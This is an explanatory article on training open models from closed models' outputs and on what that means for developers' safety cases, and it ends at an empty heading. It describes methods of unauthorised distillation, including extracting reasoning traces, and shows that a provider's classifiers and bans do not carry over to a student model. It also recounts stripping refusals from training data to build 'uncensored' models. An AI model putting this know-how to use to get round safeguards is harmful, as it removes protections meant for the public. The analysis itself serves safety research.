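# Open models distilled from closed-model outputs and the limits of closed developers' safety cases

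## What is distillation, and what does a developer's safety case claim?

Distillation is a way of training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher is usually the stronger model, and the student is cheaper to run. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), a post by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes distillation as a routine way for leading labs to produce smaller, cheaper versions of their own models for customers.

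Distillation becomes a safety question when the teacher is closed and the student is open. A closed model's weights (the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves) stay with its developer, and everyone else uses the model through an app or a programming interface (API). Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and change it. Distillation produces a different model that answers somewhat like the closed one, without exposing the closed model's weights. How closely the two models match varies enormously. The closed developer may have argued, in writing and with evidence, that its model is safe to offer to the public, and that argument may rely on protections that exist only on the developer's own service.

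### Training on text and training on probabilities

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, picks one and adds it to the text.

To distill from text, someone chooses prompts that exercise the skills they want, sends them to the teacher, and saves its replies. They then fine-tune the student (continue training a model that already works) to predict those replies. For a prompt x and a teacher's reply y, training reduces the sum of −log q(next token of y, given x and the reply so far) over the tokens of y, where q is the probability the student assigns. This makes the student assign higher probability to the tokens the teacher wrote.

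In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected replies from OpenAI's closed GPT-5-Chat to 200,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, then trained open-weight students of 3 to 14 billion parameters on the result. Training took three passes through the data, or about 2,400 updates of the weights. This method requires nothing from the teacher's developer except answers to prompts.

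In the original method, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained the student to match the probabilities that the teacher gave to every possible answer, including the wrong ones. In their example, a good image classifier shown a picture of a BMW gives a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot". The ratio between the two contains information about which classes the teacher treats as similar, which the label "BMW" does not. On handwritten digits, their large network made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network made 146 when trained alone and 74 when it also had to match the large network's probabilities. They also removed every 3 from the student's training data. After they corrected a single bias setting, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, because the teacher's probabilities for images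 of other digits indicated which of those images looked a bit like a 3.

The equivalent for a language model is to match the teacher's whole probability distribution at every token. Researchers call this white-box distillation, and they call training on text alone black-box distillation. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) points out that the white-box method needs the teacher's full distribution and a shared tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens), and that the strongest closed teachers usually supply neither. According to OpenAI's API reference for *Create chat completion*, a customer can request log probabilities for at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position, and support for such settings varies by model. Those 20 tokens can hold most of the probability, but they still fall well short of the full distribution.

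A second drawback of text is that it mixes the teacher's decisions with its phrasing, and a small student uses some of its capacity to learn the phrasing. Chi and colleagues found that plain fine-tuning gave their student models more word-for-word overlap with GPT-5-Chat, and lower scores, than their alternative method did.

### What a teacher can supply, and with whose permission

A teacher can supply answers, reasoning traces, or grades for the student's own attempts. Supplying answers is the simplest method and requires only the procedure above.

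Reasoning traces are the step-by-step text that many current models write before the final answer. They show the student how to reach the answer, and providers of closed models typically hide them. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) suggests that training on reasoning helps the student. The teacher, GPT-5.6-Luna, shows its answers but not its own traces, so a second model wrote plausible reasoning for each answer. Students trained on the reconstructed reasoning and the answers beat students trained on the answers alone by 8.93 points on one maths benchmark and 6.40 on another.

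Grades work differently because the student attempts each problem itself. The teacher marks the attempt, and reinforcement learning makes well-marked behaviour more likely. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version that needs only text. For each problem, the teacher model compares four teacher answers with eight student attempts and writes a weighted list of criteria, such as whether the argument is coherent or whether a factorisation is right. It then checks each attempt against each criterion without seeing which model wrote it. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the attempt passes.

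The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from an industry body of large AI developers, sorts the field by permission. Authorised distillation happens inside a company, or with an open model whose licence allows it. Adversarial distillation often involves covert or indirect access, relies on outputs alone, and often breaks the developer's terms. The brief lists five methods, which fit fairly well onto answers, traces and grades:

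- Synthetic data generation collects prompts and answers.
- Chain-of-thought exfiltration uses prompts that get the model to write out its reasoning.
- Chain-of-thought critiquing gives the model a draft of some reasoning and asks for improvements.
- Autograding asks the model to mark work and explain its whole marking method.
- Prompt generation for reinforcement learning trains a separate model to tell the teacher's replies from the student's, then rewards the student for fooling it.

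That last method, which Chi and colleagues used, derives a kind of grade from ordinary answers without the teacher grading anything.

None of these techniques is forbidden in itself, and the brief concedes that all of them have benign uses. OpenAI's API has a setting that stores a customer's outputs for use in OpenAI's own distillation product. Forbidden distillation is technically the same but lacks permission. The brief calls people who distill without permission "malicious actors", which conflates breaking a contract with meaning harm. "Forbidden" is a plainer word for what they do, since a start-up that trains a cheap bookkeeping assistant on outputs it had no right to use has broken a contract but may mean no harm.

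### Measuring how much comes across

A raw score says little about distillation, since a student may have been good already. The usual yardstick is the gap recovered, the share of the original distance between student and teacher that training closes:

gap recovered = (trained student − untrained student) / (teacher − untrained student)

"Untrained" means before distillation. If the student starts at 20, the teacher scores 80 and the student ends at 44, the gap recovered is (44 − 20) / (80 − 20) = 24/60 = 0.4. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II* (2026) explains that zero means the student has made no progress towards the teacher, one means it matches the teacher, and anything above one means it outscores the teacher.

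Hong and colleagues measured how well each kind of supervision worked in a matched comparison, using a student model with 4 billion parameters. They chose an open-weight teacher so that they could also test supervision from its probabilities. The scores are averages over four sets of competition maths problems.

| What the student learned from | Score | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained student) | 15.63 | 0 |
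| Teacher's answers | 17.29 | 0.04 |
| Teacher's probabilities, on the student's own attempts | 32.82 | 0.42 |
| Teacher's text-only grades | 45.87 | 0.74 |
| (Teacher itself) | 56.46 | 1 |

Answers alone barely improved the student. Grades worked better than even the teacher's probabilities, which suggests that keeping those probabilities private protects a model less than it seems to. The method also worked with a closed teacher. With GPT-5.2-chat as the grader, the same student's score rose from 7.08% to 41.67% on one of the four sets. These results cover only one small student and one narrow skill, so the ranking could well differ for other students or skills.

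The ratio is also unstable when teacher and student start with similar scores. In the tests by Chi and colleagues, a 14-billion-parameter student began at 50.0 against the teacher's 51.7 and finished at 52.1, so a gain of 2.1 points became a gap recovered of 1.24. On another test set, where the starting gap was only 0.7 points, plain fine-tuning lowered the same student's score by 0.9 points, which gives a ratio of about −1.3. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) notes this instability and reports the absolute changes next to every ratio. It also shows that transfer can be uneven within a single task, since a student that learned to summarise documents recovered 92% of the gap on length and 12% on faithfulness to the source. A figure for one skill is therefore weak evidence about any other, including dangerous ones.

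### Safety training and system-level safeguards

The Frontier Model Forum's brief warns that forbidden distillation may copy a model's capabilities without its safety measures. Anthropic considers distilled models unlikely to keep those measures. But "safety measures" covers two different things, and distillation affects them differently.

Safety training changes a model's weights, so any copy of those weights includes its effects. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of good refusals, use reinforcement learning on people's preferences between replies, or have another AI system judge replies against written principles. The training also affects the model's output, and a student model could in principle learn to refuse by training on the refusals in that output, though it is unclear how durable that behavior would be. A separate Frontier Model Forum report on mitigations notes that harmful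 fine-tuning can quickly remove a model's safety training, sometimes with a few dozen examples.

System-level safeguards operate outside the model. They include classifiers that block dangerous prompts and replies, account monitoring, human review of flagged conversations, identity checks, and tiers of access. The provider runs all of these on its own service and none are in the weights, so fine-tuning a student model on the provider's outputs cannot copy them. They can affect what the student learns, because a blocked reply never reaches the person collecting training data. But once the student is trained, the provider's classifiers do not screen its prompts or replies.

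### What a safety case is

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a claim-by-claim argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The idea comes from industries such as nuclear power and petrochemicals. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics there complained that following design rules did not make companies think about whether the whole system was safe. A safety case requires the developer to show that the whole system is safe enough, and the system is considered unsafe until the argument is persuasive.

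A safety case has four parts. The claim, which Buhl and colleagues call the objective, is what the developer aims to establish. In their sketch, it amounts to a chance below one in ten million per year that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The argument breaks the claim into smaller claims that together imply it, and the evidence, such as test results and expert judgement, supports those smaller claims. The scope lists the conditions under which the case holds: whether the developer will release the weights or offer only an API, which safeguards are running, which changes would require a new case, and which uses are excluded. Buhl and colleagues add in a footnote that the developer may have to explain how it will prevent the excluded uses. Distillation that a provider's terms of service forbid seems to be one of them.

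*Safety Cases* (2024) sorts the arguments developers can make for safety into inability, control, trustworthiness and deference to other AI systems. For misuse by customers, the relevant distinction is between inability and control, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) bases its treatment of misuse on those two arguments.

In an argument from inability, the developer claims that its model cannot do something dangerous. The evidence is that the model fails test tasks that stand in for the real harm. Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to rely on this argument, and expected it to stop working as models improved.

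An argument from safeguards, which is a control argument applied to misuse, concedes that the model would be dangerous without protections. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer whose unprotected assistant would help someone cause large-scale harm. The developer adds refusal training, identity checks, classifiers, account bans and daily patching of newly found vulnerabilities. It then pays a red team, people hired to break the protections, and records how long they need to get harmful requests answered. That time goes into a model of a novice attacker with little expertise and under $30,000. Suppose the novice's plan needs 60 requests, which would take 20 days with an unprotected assistant, and evading the safeguards adds 100 days. The novice's chance of success on day 120 is then what it would have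 been on day 20 without safeguards, and many people will have given up by then. The developer compares the remaining risk with the risk if it had offered no assistant at all. The claim holds if the difference stays under a set threshold and the developer can fix or restrict the service within a month of a problem arising.

All of those measurements are about the provider's own service. The 100 days are the time it takes to get past this provider's classifiers and bans. The evidence that the safeguards will stay in place includes a judgement that nobody outside the developer is likely to be both willing and able to remove them. The case also assumes that the assistant adds serious risk only by helping novices along one particular route to harm. That assumption doesn't cover someone collecting training data, who may be an expert with a large budget asking only about ordinary maths and code.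 A red team that sends harmful requests would not be testing for this kind of use.

A student model never had the safeguards that surrounded its teacher, so nobody has to remove them. It runs on other people's computers, where the teacher's provider cannot ban accounts or withdraw access. The remaining barriers to harm are any tendency to refuse that the student learned in training and any gaps in what it learned of the teacher's abilities. An argument that the teacher is incapable of a harmful task holds up better, because such a teacher has no working answers to pass on, although the student may learn the skill elsewhere. Clymer and colleagues limit their example to protections on an API. Within that limit, every step of the argument could be sound while a student trained on the assistant's answers helps people do what the safeguards were meant to block.

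## What did the first open models trained on OpenAI models' answers gain?

In early 2023 Meta let approved researchers download LLaMA, a family of language models with roughly 7 to 65 billion parameters. LLaMA was a base model, which means it had learned to continue internet text but had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Turning a base model into a useful chatbot takes thousands of instructions paired with good answers. Paying people to write these is expensive, but OpenAI's models could write them for a few hundred dollars.

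### Alpaca and Vicuna

In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford (2023) started with 175 human-written instructions and answers. They used examples from this set to prompt text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3.5 generation, for more. This produced 52,000 distinct instructions with answers for under $500 in API fees. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them took three hours on eight data-centre chips and cost less than $100.

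Five members of the team then compared Alpaca with its teacher, text-davinci-003, on everyday tasks such as writing emails, without knowing which model had written which answer. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. The result surprised the team, who warned that the test was small and not very diverse. They also noticed that Alpaca's answers were short, like its teacher's, and that it made things up more often than text-davinci-003. For example, it gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam, which lost that status in 1974.

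Vicuna followed about two weeks later. The Vicuna Team (2023), mostly students at American universities, collected about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their chats with ChatGPT, so they didn't need to query OpenAI's models for training data. Fine-tuning the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on these conversations cost around $300. The team had GPT-4 score answers to 80 questions, and Vicuna's total was 92% of ChatGPT's. This was the source of the project's well-known claim of "90% of ChatGPT quality". The team called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and noted that GPT-4 was not very good at judging code and maths.

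Both teams acknowledged OpenAI's terms but built their models anyway. Taori and colleagues restricted Alpaca to academic research because LLaMA's licence barred commercial use, OpenAI's terms barred developing models that compete with OpenAI, and the team had not designed adequate safety measures. The Vicuna Team limited its demo to non-commercial use, citing LLaMA's licence, OpenAI's terms and ShareGPT's privacy practices. It published the model's weights but kept the conversations private.

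The system-level safeguards on Alpaca's public demo were a filter that used OpenAI's moderation service and a watermark in the model's outputs. According to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023), the team shut the demo down on 21 March, citing hosting costs and "the inadequacies of our content filters". The code stayed online, and by early April more than 2,400 people had copied it. One spin-off could run on a Raspberry Pi, a $55 computer the size of a credit card. Taori and colleagues had already written that people could get around the filter and the watermark by training their own models.

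### The case that imitation was a false promise

Tatsunori Hashimoto, one of Alpaca's authors, doubted that $600 had bought a model as good as OpenAI's, which would have left closed developers with little to protect. He told The Stanford Daily that much of Alpaca's performance came from LLaMA.

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) systematically tested what open models gain from training on ChatGPT's answers. The researchers trained GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion, using between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of data. Their main dataset covered a broad range of tasks and combined about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from an existing research collection and 10,000 exchanges from public chat servers. A second, narrow dataset contained 6,000 short factual questions and answers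 that ChatGPT generated in the style of Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia.

About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, again without knowing which was which. They judged around 70% of the best student's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. The prompts included no coding, because crowd workers could not check code reliably. Ratings soon stopped improving with more training data but kept improving with larger students.

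Benchmarks gave a much less flattering picture. The authors used Natural Questions, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects (MMLU) and a set of short programming tasks (HumanEval). Training on the broad dataset improved the students on none of them, and sometimes made them worse. The Natural Questions scores also allow a calculation of the gap recovered:

| Training data | 7B student | Gap recovered | 13B student | Gap recovered |
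|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | −0.50 | 15 | −0.45 |
| Narrow factual questions | 22 | 0.36 | 27 | 0.64 |
| (ChatGPT itself) | 31 | 1 | 31 | 1 |

Style changed far more. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA did the same 13% of the time before training and 81% of the time after training on 150 million tokens. ChatGPT itself used a list again 83% of the time when given the same prompt a second time, so training closed 97% of the gap. Tone changed even faster, with GPT-4 judging 57% of LLaMA's answers authoritative before training and 99% after 20 million tokens. In one example, ChatGPT and the student model each explained how one reinforcement learning method improves on another. Both answers had an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but ChatGPT's was mostly right and the student's was wrong throughout.

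Gudibande and colleagues explained this by arguing that a model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to bring out that knowledge. Pretraining uses roughly a thousand times more text than their imitation data contained. Answers are laid out the same way in nearly every ChatGPT conversation, while any particular fact may appear once or never, so layout is probably easier to pick up. Fine-tuning on answers the student has no basis for could also do harm, by training it to guess.

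The crowd workers, who lacked the expertise and time to check facts, often missed the errors. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as theirs, which casts doubt on Vicuna's 92% score. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) later found in *How Far Can Camels Go?* that GPT-4 tended to prefer 13-billion-parameter student models that gave longer, more varied answers. Its preferences had a correlation of 0.96 with the average number of different tokens per answer.

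The study covered only fine-tuning on answers. Gudibande and colleagues said that using the teacher's feedback in reinforcement learning, or choosing prompts more cleverly, might change the result. In a later comparison by Hong and colleagues, a teacher's grades helped far more than its answers, which suggests that Gudibande and colleagues were right to be careful.

The narrow dataset also worked better than the paper's title suggests. Its six thousand examples closed nearly two thirds of the larger student's gap on the skill they targeted. Someone who wants a single dangerous skill from a closed model doesn't need to match it at everything else, so the failure of broad imitation supports a safety case less than it seems to. But recalling Wikipedia facts is very different from carrying out a complex harmful task, and the experiment doesn't show how well the ability to do such a task would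 transfer.

### A partial reply

Wang and colleagues, writing a few weeks later, disagreed with part of this. They fine-tuned LLaMA on 12 instruction datasets, some by people and some by OpenAI's models, and tested each resulting student on a range of skills. These are the results for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA and ShareGPT conversations, with the gap recovered calculated from their scores:

| Skill tested | Before | After | ChatGPT | Gap recovered |
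|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam knowledge (MMLU) | 42.3 | 49.3 | 67.9 | 0.27 |
| School maths | 14.5 | 27.0 | 76.0 | 0.20 |
| Programming | 28.6 | 34.1 | 88.4 | 0.09 |
| Varied reasoning | 39.3 | 40.4 | 66.1 | 0.04 |
| Questions in 11 languages | 43.2 | 30.5 | 51.9 | −1.46 |

Researchers concluded that training open models on OpenAI models' answers could improve them significantly if the answers covered a wide enough range of skills. None of the open models came close to ChatGPT in every area, but some of their gains clearly went beyond style.

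These gains may not be knowledge from ChatGPT. One dataset that contained no output from a closed model raised the exam score to 50.6, slightly more than ShareGPT did, and human-written worked solutions raised the maths score to 40.0. LLaMA may already have contained knowledge that its scores didn't reflect, and several kinds of data may have taught it how to answer a test question. A difference in method supports this explanation. Gudibande and colleagues put five example questions with answers before each exam question, which showed the format even to LLaMA without fine-tuning, while Wang and colleagues gave no examples. The examples can't explain all the differences between the two studies' results, because neither group gave any on the programming tasks and only Wang and colleagues found a gain there, on a measure that allowed ten attempts per task.

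### Who decides whether refusals come across

Students also picked up some of ChatGPT's caution, although nobody had set out to copy OpenAI's safety training. Gudibande and colleagues tested their students on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that can lead a model to produce abusive language. Students trained on more imitation data produced less toxic outputs because they had learned to decline in much the way ChatGPT does.

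How much caution a student learned depended heavily on the dataset. Wang and colleagues tested models for hateful language about different groups of people, and the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA produced toxic output 82.6% of the time before fine-tuning. Training on ShareGPT conversations cut that to 2.5%, well below ChatGPT's own 27.7%, and the researchers suspected that the student had learned to refuse anything even moderately toxic. Alpaca's data cut it only to 58.1%, and Code-Alpaca, a set of programming exercises from the same teacher as Alpaca's, raised it to 92.0%. All of this data came from OpenAI's models, but programming exercises rarely give a teacher reason to refuse. Offensive language is also a mild harm, so these figures are weak evidence of whether a student would refuse to help with a weapon.

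Community developers soon found that they could control whether a student model learned its teacher's refusals. WizardLM, another LLaMA student, was trained on 70,000 instructions and answers from OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, according to Willison's *Comparing two training datasets using sqlite-utils*. The developer Eric Hartford published retrained "uncensored" versions. His *Uncensored Models* explains that students of ChatGPT refuse requests because their training data includes ChatGPT's refusals, from which they learn when to refuse and how to word it. Hartford removed the refusals, along with answers that seemed biased, and otherwise trained the model as its original makers had. The model card for one version, QuixiAI's *WizardLM 13B Uncensored*, describes the aim as a model without built-in alignment, so that others could add whatever kind they wanted. It also warns users that the model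 has no guardrails.

Hartford thought OpenAI's approach was pretty good for a public service, but objected to building it into a model that people run on their own computers. There it might hinder a novelist writing murderous characters or impose American cultural norms on people from other cultures. Removing it has real uses, but also removes refusals for people who mean harm.

Hartford reported that the new model was "much more compliant" but gave no measured refusal rate, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, the two versions of WizardLM had the same teacher and base model, and differed mainly in which answers were selected for training. Whoever selects the data decides whether the student sees the teacher's refusals, and the closed provider does not control that choice. Releasing uncensored models has since become common. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted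 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, from January 2024 to March 2026. That count includes open-weight models whether or not they learned from a closed teacher.

### Orca, and what later work overturned

Mukherjee and colleagues introduced Orca in 2023 to try to correct a problem with student models, which had learned to sound right. In *A Survey on Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2024) describe its method, "explanation tuning", as training the student on the teacher's explanations and step-by-step thinking as well as its answers. Orca's training also drew on a large existing collection of task instructions, which covered a wider range of problems than chat logs would. Xu and colleagues write that extensive experiments confirmed the benefit of distilling this kind of thinking.

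For reasoning at least, later work with full reasoning traces overturned the 2023 advice that imitation was a poor substitute for other ways of improving a model. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek's own reasoning model clearly beat a model of the same size trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) puts their average scores at 71.55 and 58.45. In a similar comparison at Mistral, a French developer, the student won by much less, 60.71 to 58.91.

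The idea that fine-tuning only brings out what a model already knows has also weakened. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that distillation could take a 7-billion-parameter student past its base model's reasoning limits. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) partly supports the older view. When a student learned only its teacher's patterns of reasoning, it got more problems right in a few attempts, but the base model caught up when both were given many attempts. The student could solve a wider range of problems only when the teacher's data added new knowledge. This fits the 2023 results fairly well, since the narrow dataset supplied the kind of facts needed for its test and the chat logs mostly didn't.

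More recent distilled models also show mimicry. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) compared the effort reasoning models spend on different problems with the time people take to solve them. Distilled students matched the human pattern less well than their base models did, and had little structural resemblance to their teacher, DeepSeek-R1. The comparison measures how a model distributes its effort, so a student could do worse than its base model on it and still get more answers right.

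## What changes when the student learns from reasoning traces?

The students in the 2023 experiments learned mostly from finished answers. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that writes a long chain of thought before it answers. By January 2025 at least two teams had published students trained on long chains of thought.

A worked solution gives a student many small steps to learn, while an answer alone leaves it to learn one very large step. In one example from the training data behind *DeepSeek-R1*, the task is to find the whole number n for which the smallest possible value of a certain sum is also a whole number. The answer is 12. A student that sees only the question and "12" has a token or two to predict and isn't shown how to reach the answer. In the trace, the model treats the sum as a distance and finds that its smallest value is the square root of n⁴ + 289. It then writes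 "Wait, that seems too simplified" and rechecks its steps. After confirming them, it concludes that n⁴ + 289 must be a perfect square, factorises 289, discards a pair of factors that would make n zero, and checks 12 in the formula.

Fine-tuning trains the student to predict each line of a reasoning trace, and the student has a fair chance of getting each one right. The maths traces in DeepSeek's data averaged about 6,100 tokens, some of which were part of checks and reversals. These teach the student when to recheck its work, for instance after reaching a result too easily. Human solutions rarely teach this, because people tend to leave out their reflection and checking when they write up a solution.

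*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) compares students trained on whole traces with students trained on final answers alone. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 74.9% on school word problems after training on traces and 6.1% after training on answers. On competition problems, the scores were 44.2% and 10.4%. The comparison probably exaggerates the value of traces, because a student trained on bare answers also learns to skip the working, and so misses problems it might otherwise have solved. A closed model's visible reply also usually contains more than a bare answer. DeepSeek's example, for instance, ends with a tidy derivation that leaves out the doubts and dead ends.

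### An open teacher: DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese developer DeepSeek built R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, largely by reinforcement learning. For an early version, R1-Zero, the reward depended only on whether the final answer was right and in the required format. During training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem contest for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces grew longer, and it started to re-check its work and try other approaches, although the reward didn't depend on either behavior.

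DeepSeek then assembled about 800,000 training samples. Roughly 600,000 were reasoning problems, mostly maths and code. An intermediate version of R1 attempted each problem several times, and DeepSeek kept only the attempts that were correct and readable. The other 200,000 covered tasks such as writing, factual questions and translation. The samples averaged about 5,400 tokens each, so the whole set came to about 4.3 billion tokens, nearly 30 times as many as in the largest set Gudibande and colleagues tried in 2023.

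The students were open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek only fine-tuned them on this data. It did not give them the final stage of reinforcement learning that R1 received for helpfulness and harmlessness, and this omission matters for their safety scores.

DeepSeek allowed this distillation. It released R1 under the permissive MIT licence and told customers that they could use outputs from its API for fine-tuning and distillation. The results therefore show how much traces can transfer when nobody is trying to prevent it. Closed models may still have contributed slightly, since the web pages used to pretrain R1's base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek acknowledges that the base model may have gained some knowledge from them indirectly.

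These are the scores, in per cent, for some of the students and for comparison models:

| Model | AIME 2024 | Graduate-level science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Distilled Llama, 70B | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen, 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
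| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The smallest student solved three times as many AIME math contest problems as GPT-4o but did much worse at science and programming, so a high AIME score is poor evidence of general ability.

Of the two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models, the one trained with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on maths, code and science problems scored 47.0% on AIME, while the one trained on R1's traces scored 72.6%. In reinforcement learning, a model has to produce good reasoning by itself before the reward can strengthen it, and small models often don't. DeepSeek's early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters made no meaningful progress on AIME, and their longer answers became repetitive. A 7-billion-parameter model specialised in maths did later reach 22.3%, so small size doesn't rule out progress. The comparison leaves out the cost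 of training R1, but that cost falls on whoever trains the teacher, and anyone who can get the traces avoids it.

### A thousand traces from a closed teacher

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a closed teacher, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, whose API at the time returned its reasoning along with its answers. They collected traces for 59,029 questions and narrowed these to 1,000. They dropped badly formatted questions and those that either of two Qwen models could already solve, then sampled across 50 subject areas with a preference for long traces. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 data-centre chips.

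The student's score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% (8 problems) to 50.0% (15 problems). The teacher scored 60.0% (18 problems), so the student recovered 0.70 of the original gap.

A technique called budget forcing helped the student solve two more problems. When the student tries to stop thinking, the software inserts "Wait" and makes it continue. In one example, the student counted two r's in "raspberry", reread the word after the inserted "Wait", and found the third. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) questions whether the student reliably improves with more thinking. It argues that cutting a model's thinking short is an easy way to produce a graph on which more thinking looks better, and that the real aim is to beat the model's original performance. That criticism does not apply to the first seven problems, which the student gained from fine-tuning alone.

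Only 53.6% of the 1,000 traces ended in a correct answer. The team accepted this because it wanted the student to learn the process of reasoning. The choice of questions seemed to matter more, since training on 1,000 chosen at random gave a score of only 36.7%. Training on all 59,000 traces gave 53.3%, one problem more than the selected 1,000, and used 394 chip-hours instead of 7. But the test had so few problems that the 95% confidence interval for that difference ran from 13 points worse to 20 points better, so the result doesn't show that extra data is useless.

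### More than a million traces

For smaller students, extra data clearly helps. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on how to build a set of reasoning traces, then published one with 1.2 million examples. About 850,000 of these are maths, 250,000 code and 100,000 science. The table shows how 7-billion-parameter students improved over four generations of data, starting with an earlier set from the company Bespoke Labs:

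| Training set | Examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 14.3 | 12.7 |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 29.3 | 25.3 |
| OpenThoughts2 | 1 million | 60.7 | 38.7 |
| OpenThoughts3 | 1.2 million | 69.0 | 53.3 |

DeepSeek's own 7-billion-parameter student scored 38.0 on AIME 2025, so an open project had beaten it by 15 points within months.

The last generation added relatively few examples, so much of its gain must have come from better choices, including the choice of teacher. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, scores lower than DeepSeek-R1 on several tests, by 23 points on one of them. Yet students trained on QwQ-32B's traces scored higher on average than those trained on DeepSeek-R1's, by 1.9 points with code traces and 2.6 points with maths traces. A closed provider therefore can't assume that only its strongest model is worth copying.

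Guha and colleagues also tried many ways of filtering out bad answers, and none worked better than keeping every answer. That fits the s1 result, where nearly half the traces were wrong. Asking the teacher the same question 16 times worked about as well as finding new questions, so a large dataset doesn't need an equally large supply of problems.

### Does distillation add ability or draw it out?

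Surprisingly, fine-tuning on 1,000 traces, half of them wrong, nearly doubled a model's score. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the trillions of tokens used in pretraining already included a great deal of reasoning, and that fine-tuning "just activates" an ability the base model already had. Gudibande and colleagues gave much the same explanation for the chatbots of 2023.

If that is right, a weaker base model should get less from the same data, and it does. Muennighoff and colleagues list a 32-billion-parameter student that scored 63.3% on AIME 2024 after training on 17,000 examples from Bespoke Labs. A 7-billion-parameter student trained on the Bespoke-Stratos set, which is the same size, scored 14.3%. In the trace-rewriting experiments, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 8.2% on competition maths after training on traces, only slightly more than the 6.5% it scored after training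 on answers. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) identifies limited knowledge of the subject as a possible cause, because small models specialised in maths usually had less trouble with long traces than small general models.

Tests that give models many attempts at each problem provide evidence on the other side. A measure called pass@k counts the problems a model solves at least once in k tries. If training only made an existing ability more reliable, the base model should catch up as k grows. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* found that DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student scored well above its base model at every k, while reinforcement learning on the same base did not extend the range of problems it could solve. *Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning* (2025) also reports that distillation substantially raised a small model's pass@k,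 and that reinforcement learning then added about 7 points.

DeepSeek's student, however, learned from 800,000 samples rather than 1,000. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025), which is closer to the s1 experiment, found that training on a small number of distilled examples could beat reinforcement learning on the same base model. The distilled model more often tried several approaches and commented on its own progress, and these habits are the likely reason for the gain, according to the paper.

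Most plausibly, a small set of traces mainly teaches a capable base model working habits that let it use knowledge it already has, while a very large set can also supply some knowledge it lacks. This fits what *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* found about new knowledge.

For a dangerous skill, much then depends on what the open base model already knows. A thousand traces from a closed model probably won't supply specialist knowledge that the base model lacks, but they might be enough to make existing knowledge usable. In that case, traces from an open teacher such as R1 might do the same, and the closed model would account for less of the added risk than the jump in scores suggests. Base models also keep improving, so the same thousand traces could draw out more each year.

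### Where trace distillation breaks down

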